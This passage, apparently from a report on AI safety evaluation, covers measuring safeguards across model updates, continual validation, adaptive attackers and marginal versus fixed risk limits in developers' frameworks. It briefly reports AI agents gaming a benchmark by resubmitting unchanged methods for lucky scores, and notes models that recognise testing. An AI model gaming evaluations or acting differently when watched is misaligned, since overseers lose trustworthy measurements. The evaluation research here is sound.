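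The researchers do not treat the second comparison as direct. The best of 150 noisy scores will usually be too high, as with the best arm in an adaptive trial. To limit this bias, they used the unseen benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then tested the winner in simulated conversations they had not used to choose it. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. The researchers detected cheating of some kind in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs and excluded those runs.

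The study's main measure has a weakness that grows as models improve. It is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share closed = (score with the method − baseline score) / (perfect score − baseline score)

A rise in the safety score from 80% to 90% closes half the gap to 100%, and so does a rise from 97% to 98.5%. But an error of 1 percentage point in the final score changes that share by 5 percentage points in the first case and about 33 in the second. Reporting the baseline alongside the share closed would let readers judge how much a small error could affect it.

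### Reusing trial results where two versions agree

Automated tests are cheap enough to repeat for each new model, but trials with people are not. In *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a way to reuse data from earlier trials of AI models that flag patients at high risk of a disease. A trial of the first model randomises the patients it flags to extra care, such as an MRI scan, or to usual care. When a second model arrives, researchers can apply it to the old trial's records to see which of those patients it would also have flagged. The old trial has already shown how the extra care affected them, so the new trial has to recruit mainly patients whom only the second model flags.

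If c is the share of the new model's high-risk patients whom the old model also flagged, then

effect for the new model = c × effect in patients flagged by both + (1 − c) × effect in patients flagged only by the new model

In case studies of breast cancer, heart disease and sepsis, c ranged from 46.6% to 64.8% for pairs of models that predicted the same outcome, when each flagged the riskiest 5% of cases. It was 2.5% and 14.2% for pairs that predicted different outcomes. In a simulated trial of MRI scans for women at high risk of breast cancer, reuse cut the number of new patients from 20,392 to 10,889 and saved about $2.9 million.

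Reusing patients from both arms of a randomised trial is safer than reusing only earlier controls, because a later change in care doesn't bias the comparison between the arms. The change can still make the result out of date. Nercessian and colleagues give the example of more high-risk women taking tamoxifen, which lowers the risk of breast cancer. If this halved the incidence of advanced cancer from 2% to 1%, a scan that prevents 30% of cases would now prevent 0.3 cases per 100 women instead of 0.6. With 46.6% of the evidence coming from the old trial, researchers would estimate 0.44.

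The method works because a risk model affects patients only through the care it triggers. An MRI scan is the same whichever model recommended it. The equivalent for AI safeguards is updating a filter without changing the model beneath it. Where the old and new filters both allow a request, the saved responses still apply, and researchers need new ones only where the filters disagree. If the developer replaces the underlying model, a request that both filters allow may get a different response, and the old results no longer show how harmful that response is.

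### Agreeing on changes in advance

Medical device regulation addresses the same problem with predetermined change control plans, in which the manufacturer of an AI device states in advance what it expects to change and how it will verify each change. According to Nercessian and colleagues, the FDA's guidance allows manufacturers to improve devices under such a plan without a full new submission each time.

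A test plan for an AI safeguard could list which small updates need only a short test and which larger ones, such as a new underlying model, need the full comparison with and without the safeguard. It could also set the grader, the test software and the acceptable result before anyone sees the new model's scores, so that a developer couldn't choose the most flattering comparator afterwards.

The weak point in a plan for handling model updates is deciding which changes are small. Sun and colleagues cite a hypothesis-testing AI agent that was meant to make false claims at most 10% of the time. Its estimated error rate was 8.2% with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 78% after a switch to Claude Haiku 3.5. A plan would have missed this if it treated a switch to another model from the same company as a routine update and didn't require a test of the error rate.

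### Continual validation

Even if every update is tested, frequent updates also make it more likely that a faulty version will eventually pass by luck. If each faulty version has a 5% chance of passing its test and a developer proposes 20 of them, the chance that at least one will pass is 64%. Sun and colleagues' method, continual validation, limits the chance of ever accepting a faulty version, however many updates the developer proposes.

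The method was developed for AI systems that analyse data and decide, for example, whether a generic drug is equivalent to the original. A version is faulty if it reports an effect too often when there is none. The developer freezes each new version before the validator simulates fresh data in which the correct answer is always "no effect". The version passes if the upper confidence limit on its error rate is below the allowed level in every simulated scenario.

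The confidence requirement becomes stricter with each update. Update number r may use only this much of the lifetime error limit:

δᵣ = 6(δ − δ₀) / (π²r²)

δ is the lifetime limit, and δ₀ is a small part of it reserved for the standard analysis that serves as a reference. However many updates there are, these amounts never add up to more than δ − δ₀. With the values Sun and colleagues used, 0.5% and 0.1%, the first update may use 0.24% and the tenth only 0.0024%.

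In the experiments, a Claude model proposed ten updates in a row to each of two analysts, one for drug equivalence and one for product experiments. This was repeated 20 times for each way of accepting updates. The target was an error rate of at most 5%. Power is shown as a share of what the best valid updates could have achieved.

| Rule for accepting updates | Runs that exceeded 5% error (drugs, products) | Highest error rate (drugs, products) | Power (drugs, products) |
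|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100%, 60% | 9.8%, 18.3% | – |
| Accept if power improves | 100%, 95% | 9.8%, 81.7% | – |
| Choose only from settings approved at the start | 0%, 0% | At most 5% | 52%, 80% |
| Continual validation | 0%, 0% | 4.5%, 4.4% | 82%, 96% |

Reusing the same benchmark for every update let through faulty versions in 20% of the drug runs but none of the product runs. The benchmark worked in the product runs because its scenarios happened to cover all the faults that arose there.

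Nobody has yet shown that the method works for safeguards, but Sun and colleagues note that it needs only a valid upper limit on the risk. That risk could be the rate of harmful responses. Suppose a developer wants at most a 5% lifetime chance of accepting a version that responds harmfully to more than 1% of a defined set of requests. If each version produces no harmful responses in testing, the first update needs about 350 fresh prompts, the tenth about 810 and the hundredth about 1,260. The number of prompts rises slowly, although a few harmful responses would increase it considerably.

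Comparing every update with the same reference also prevents biocreep, in which small declines from one version to the next add up. But the guarantee assumes that real data resemble the simulated data and that a version can't tell the two apart. The second assumption fails if an AI model recognises when it is being tested.

### Adversaries who adapt

People who want to misuse an AI model can read about a safeguard and plan a way around it, which a disease can't do even though it can evolve resistance to a drug. The safeguard itself therefore changes the requests that the model receives, and all three methods have to account for this.

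Data reuse is the least reliable method when attackers adapt. It assumes that if the old and new versions of a safeguard make the same decision for certain people, those people will have the same outcomes in the new study as in the old one. But attackers will move towards requests that the old filter failed to block. If the new filter also allows these requests, the old data will contain too few of them, and the safeguard will look better than it is. Reuse is still reasonable for harm that nobody intends, such as mistakes in answers to ordinary questions.

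A change control plan can still work when the model is replaced if it requires people to try new attacks on each version instead of repeating a list of old ones. It also has to let the developer respond quickly to an unforeseen attack, with a fuller evaluation afterwards.

Continual validation tests each version on data created after that version is frozen, so its guarantee holds even if whoever proposes the updates has studied all the earlier test results. The guarantee covers only the scenarios that the validator simulated, so it doesn't extend to other weaknesses that an attacker might find after release. AISI makes a similar point about its own simulations, which drew on earlier incidents. Past incidents help to show how a model may fail, but evaluators also need to find failures that no earlier model has shown.

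Average rates can be misleading about how well a safeguard protects against a persistent attacker. In the three-generation example, the safeguard cut the newest model's rate from 3% to 1.5%. If each attempt had that chance of succeeding independently, someone who tried 50 times would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once without the safeguard and a 53% chance with it. After 200 attempts, the chances would be almost 100% and 95%. Real attempts are not independent, and people who learn from their failures may succeed more often.

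Researchers can measure how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguard. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reports in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the time testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

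The baseline for this measure also changes, because testers gain experience and get better tools. If they became more skilled between the two tests, the 40-fold figure understates the improvement in the safeguards. A fairer comparison would give today's testers both the old and the new protected models in random order. Also testing the new model without its safeguard would show how much of the extra time was due to the safeguard and how much to the new model.

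## Should an AI system's risk be compared with other systems or with a fixed limit?

Rerunning old snapshots can show how much riskier a new AI system is than its predecessors, but not whether the developer should release it. That depends on whether the system's risk is compared with that of other systems or with a fixed limit. A system may add very little to the danger from rivals already available and still exceed a limit its developer set years earlier.

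### One system, two verdicts

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what is already available:

marginal risk = risk if the developer releases the system − risk if the developer withholds it

Absolute risk is the total risk with the system in use. A fixed limit caps either this total or the increase over a reference that doesn't change, such as the tools people had before AI chatbots.

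In this invented example, 200 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack with the best tools they can get. The developer of a new system has promised not to release anything that lets more than 5% of them succeed.

| Best tools available | Success rate | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines and books, without AI | 2% | 4 |
| An AI system already released by a rival | 9% | 18 |
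| The new system | 10% | 20 |

Attackers' success rate with the new system is twice the limit. But if the developer withholds it, the attackers will use the rival's system and 18 of them will succeed, so releasing the new system adds only two successful attacks a year.

"Marginal" risk can be measured against different comparators. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the marginal increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow, and measures it by dividing performance with AI by performance without it. In the example, this gives 10/2, or 5. A developer who used the rival's system as the comparator would get 10/9, or about 1.1, and could also call the result marginal risk.

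### Ten releases that each pass

Suppose a developer approves any release that is at most 5% riskier than the one before. If each of ten releases is 5% riskier than the last, risk rises by 63% (1.05¹⁰ = 1.63), although every release passes the comparison. A fixed limit of 25% above the original system's risk would block the fifth release.

| Release | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the original | Within 25% of the original? |
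|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% riskier | 5% riskier | Yes |
| 4 | 5% riskier | 22% riskier | Yes |
| 5 | 5% riskier | 28% riskier | No |
| 10 | 5% riskier | 63% riskier | No |
| 15 | 5% riskier | 108% riskier | No |

Most tests are too small to show that a new system stays within a 5% allowance. If the old system responds harmfully to 10% of prompts and the new one is no worse, a test needs about 56,000 independent prompts per system to have an 80% chance of showing that the new system's rate is below 10.5%. With 1,000 prompts per system, a test would detect a rise from 10% to 12% only about 30% of the time. Ten undetected increases of 20% each would multiply the risk by about six. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want researchers to test whether a difference lies within limits set beforehand, instead of treating a non-significant result as evidence of safety.

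A practitioner warned Paskov and colleagues of a similar drift across the whole field, calling it a "boiling frog" problem, after the fable of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating. As public models improve and ordinary software incorporates AI, an old baseline becomes an unrealistic comparison. But if researchers update the baseline every time, each new system looks like a small advance, and nobody reports how far capability has risen in total.

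The same kind of drift in non-inferiority trials is called biocreep, and the remedy is also to keep comparing with the original reference. The AI problem is worse in some respects. Biocreep was rare in simulations where new drugs varied around a stable average, but AI developers try to make every model more capable, so risk tends to rise unless safeguards keep up. Old models with downloadable weights also stay available, and attackers can pick whichever suits them best.

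In other respects, a changing baseline is easier to manage for AI. Evaluators can rerun an old snapshot of a system, and greater capability doesn't always lead to more harm, because defences can improve too.

### How developers' frameworks treat rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a model that reaches a "High" capability level to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before release. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

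The clause does not specify the starting point for measuring an increase in overall risk. If OpenAI measured each increase from its most recent adjustment, several small increases could add up, as in the ten-release example. Even when OpenAI does not use the clause, its safety advisers consider the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever they decide whether safeguards are sufficient.

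OpenAI has kept using the framework while planning to replace it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a new version was under way. In September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra became the company's first model to reach the framework's higher "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that earlier versions committed the company to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Since version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. The company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it promises to stay in line with them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing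 the same.

OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival is careless, while Anthropic adds to what it expects to do alone if rivals are careful. Some of Anthropic's plans don't depend on what others do. For example, it says it will maintain or improve its existing filters, access controls and security for models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons.

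Google DeepMind similarly warned in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

OpenAI and Anthropic still use frozen references to decide when a model has become dangerous:

| Company | Capability | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Helping novices create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
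| OpenAI | Speeding up AI research (High) | What its researchers could do in 2024 |
| OpenAI | Speeding up AI research (Critical) | Progress in 2024, achieved in a fifth of the time |
| Anthropic | Replacing rare experts in developing novel weapons | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Anthropic | Speeding up AI progress | Twice the pace expected without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained pace seen without it |

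For both companies, then, what rivals do mostly affects how much protection a dangerous model needs, not whether it counts as dangerous.

A frozen reference still leaves room for judgement. Anthropic defines doubled progress as two normal years' progress in one year. If a normal year multiplies effective computing by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company told investors it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the assessment concerned a single model, while the investor statement concerned a trend. But the normal pace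 is becoming harder to estimate, since Anthropic can no longer observe how fast its research would go without AI.

### What withholding a system achieves

The best argument for a relative standard is that withholding a system prevents little harm if equivalent systems exist. In the first example, withholding the system prevents two of 20 attacks, and the public loses any benefits the system would have had. Anthropic also argues that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen, so the argument is a forecast by a company that profits from releasing models.

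The argument is much weaker for whichever developer releases first. If attackers otherwise had no AI, a system with a 9% success rate would raise successful attacks from 4 to 18 a year. If a rival would release an equivalent six months later, withholding the system until then would prevent about seven successful attacks. A six-month gap is realistic. Dima (2026), in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*, reports that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and that Anthropic puts its lead over the main Chinese developers at six to 12 months. Expecting a rival to catch up is therefore no reason to treat a first release as harmless. OpenAI's clause is consistent with this, because it applies only after it is confirmed that someone else has released or developed such a system.

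Relative standards also fail when every developer uses them. Suppose three companies each have a system with a 9% success rate. If any one company withdrew its system, attackers would switch to another, so each company can truthfully say that its system adds no attacks. Together, the three systems cause 14 extra attacks a year. Comparing any one system with its current alternatives would miss those attacks, because the alternatives include the other two systems.

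A fixed limit of 5% would cut the total from 18 attacks to 10 if all three companies observed it, but the total would stay at 18 if only one did. This is the strongest reason to doubt unilateral limits, but it supports shared limits rather than a rule that lets each company justify its risk by citing the others' risk.

Critics have objected to letting rivals' conduct influence safety standards at all. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause when it appeared. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, one of which is that Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* against treating AI risk as a fixed probability, since developers can change the size of the risk through their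 choices. A standard that takes rivals' behaviour as given leaves out the possibility of influencing it.

Companies can exercise some restraint on their own. Dima reports that Anthropic is adding six weeks of safety work to each new model until at least January 2027. OpenAI has called for shared thresholds at which every leading developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going further. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, one of OpenAI's reasons is to protect cautious companies from a commercial disadvantage. If every developer able to reach those thresholds took part, none could justify a dangerous release by pointing to another's.

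### Reporting both comparisons

Evaluators don't have to choose one comparator. They can report each new system's risk against a frozen reference and against the best current alternative. This continues the first example over three years:

| Year | Success without AI | Best current alternative | New system | Increase over frozen reference | Increase over alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 6% | 4 points | 4 points |
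| 2 | 2% | 6% | 9% | 7 points | 3 points |
| 3 | 2% | 9% | 10% | 8 points | 1 point |

Someone who saw only the last column would think releases were becoming safer, while someone who saw only the column before it would not know that withholding the third system would achieve little. The third system's developer controls one release, but a government may be able to set rules for all of them, so they need different figures.

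According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess both overall and marginal risk. This lets the company signal that risk across the industry is too high even when its own contribution is small. But overall risk is a broader judgement than a measured comparison with a fixed reference, so outsiders will find it harder to check or track over time.

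The frozen comparison is hard to maintain when people are involved, because even a "no AI" group gradually changes. If that group's success rate rises from 2% to 3%, the uplift ratio for a system with a 10% success rate falls from 5 to 3.3. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect of safety concern, so this drift alone could move a system below that level.

Ratios are also unreliable if nobody in the reference group succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the resulting infinite ratio as a warning of a new capability, but if none of 50 people succeed, the true success rate could still be almost 6%. Researchers should therefore also report the absolute difference and its uncertainty interval.

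A saved AI model is a more stable reference than a group of people, but evaluators should still test it under current conditions. If software companies have fixed the flaws that an old model could exploit, testing the old and new models on old software will exaggerate the danger from both. Testing both on today's software shows how much more the new model can do now.

### Who keeps the reference, and when to replace it

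A developer is a poor choice to maintain the reference alone, because it benefits from a lenient comparison and may not have access to rivals' models without their safeguards. An independent body such as AISI is better placed if developers give it lasting access to fixed versions. It would have to keep the test software and tasks as well as the models, and protect all of them from theft, since a reference without safeguards could be dangerous. Paskov and colleagues suggest secure research environments where evaluators could use these fixed versions without making them public.

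The current alternative needs updating whenever a clearly more dangerous system becomes available, which may be several times a year, too often for human studies to keep up. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and running human trials only as spot checks and on models with a high predicted uplift. This would be cheap, but the relationship between scores and uplift in older models may not hold for a new kind of system.

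The frozen reference should change much less often. Good reasons to replace it are that the old software no longer runs, that the task has become too easy or too hard to distinguish between systems, or that the task no longer resembles the real threat. Replacing it on a fixed schedule, such as every year, would be a mistake because it would then be a slowly moving reference.

Evaluators must not loosen the limit by accident when they replace the reference. Suppose the old reference has a 4% success rate and the limit is 25% above it, or 5%. If the new reference has a 6% success rate and the evaluators keep the 25% allowance, the limit will rise to 7.5%. They should instead run both references on the same tasks and restate the 5% limit as about 17% below the new reference. If the new reference comes with new tasks, evaluators can run both references on both sets of tasks, but a single conversion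 may not suit every kind of system.

Raising the limit should be a separate decision, with published reasons such as better defences. OpenAI's proposal would need this safeguard too, because its limits on how far AI may surpass people rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. If each increase had to be justified only against the previous limit, the limits could drift upwards in the same way as the ten releases.
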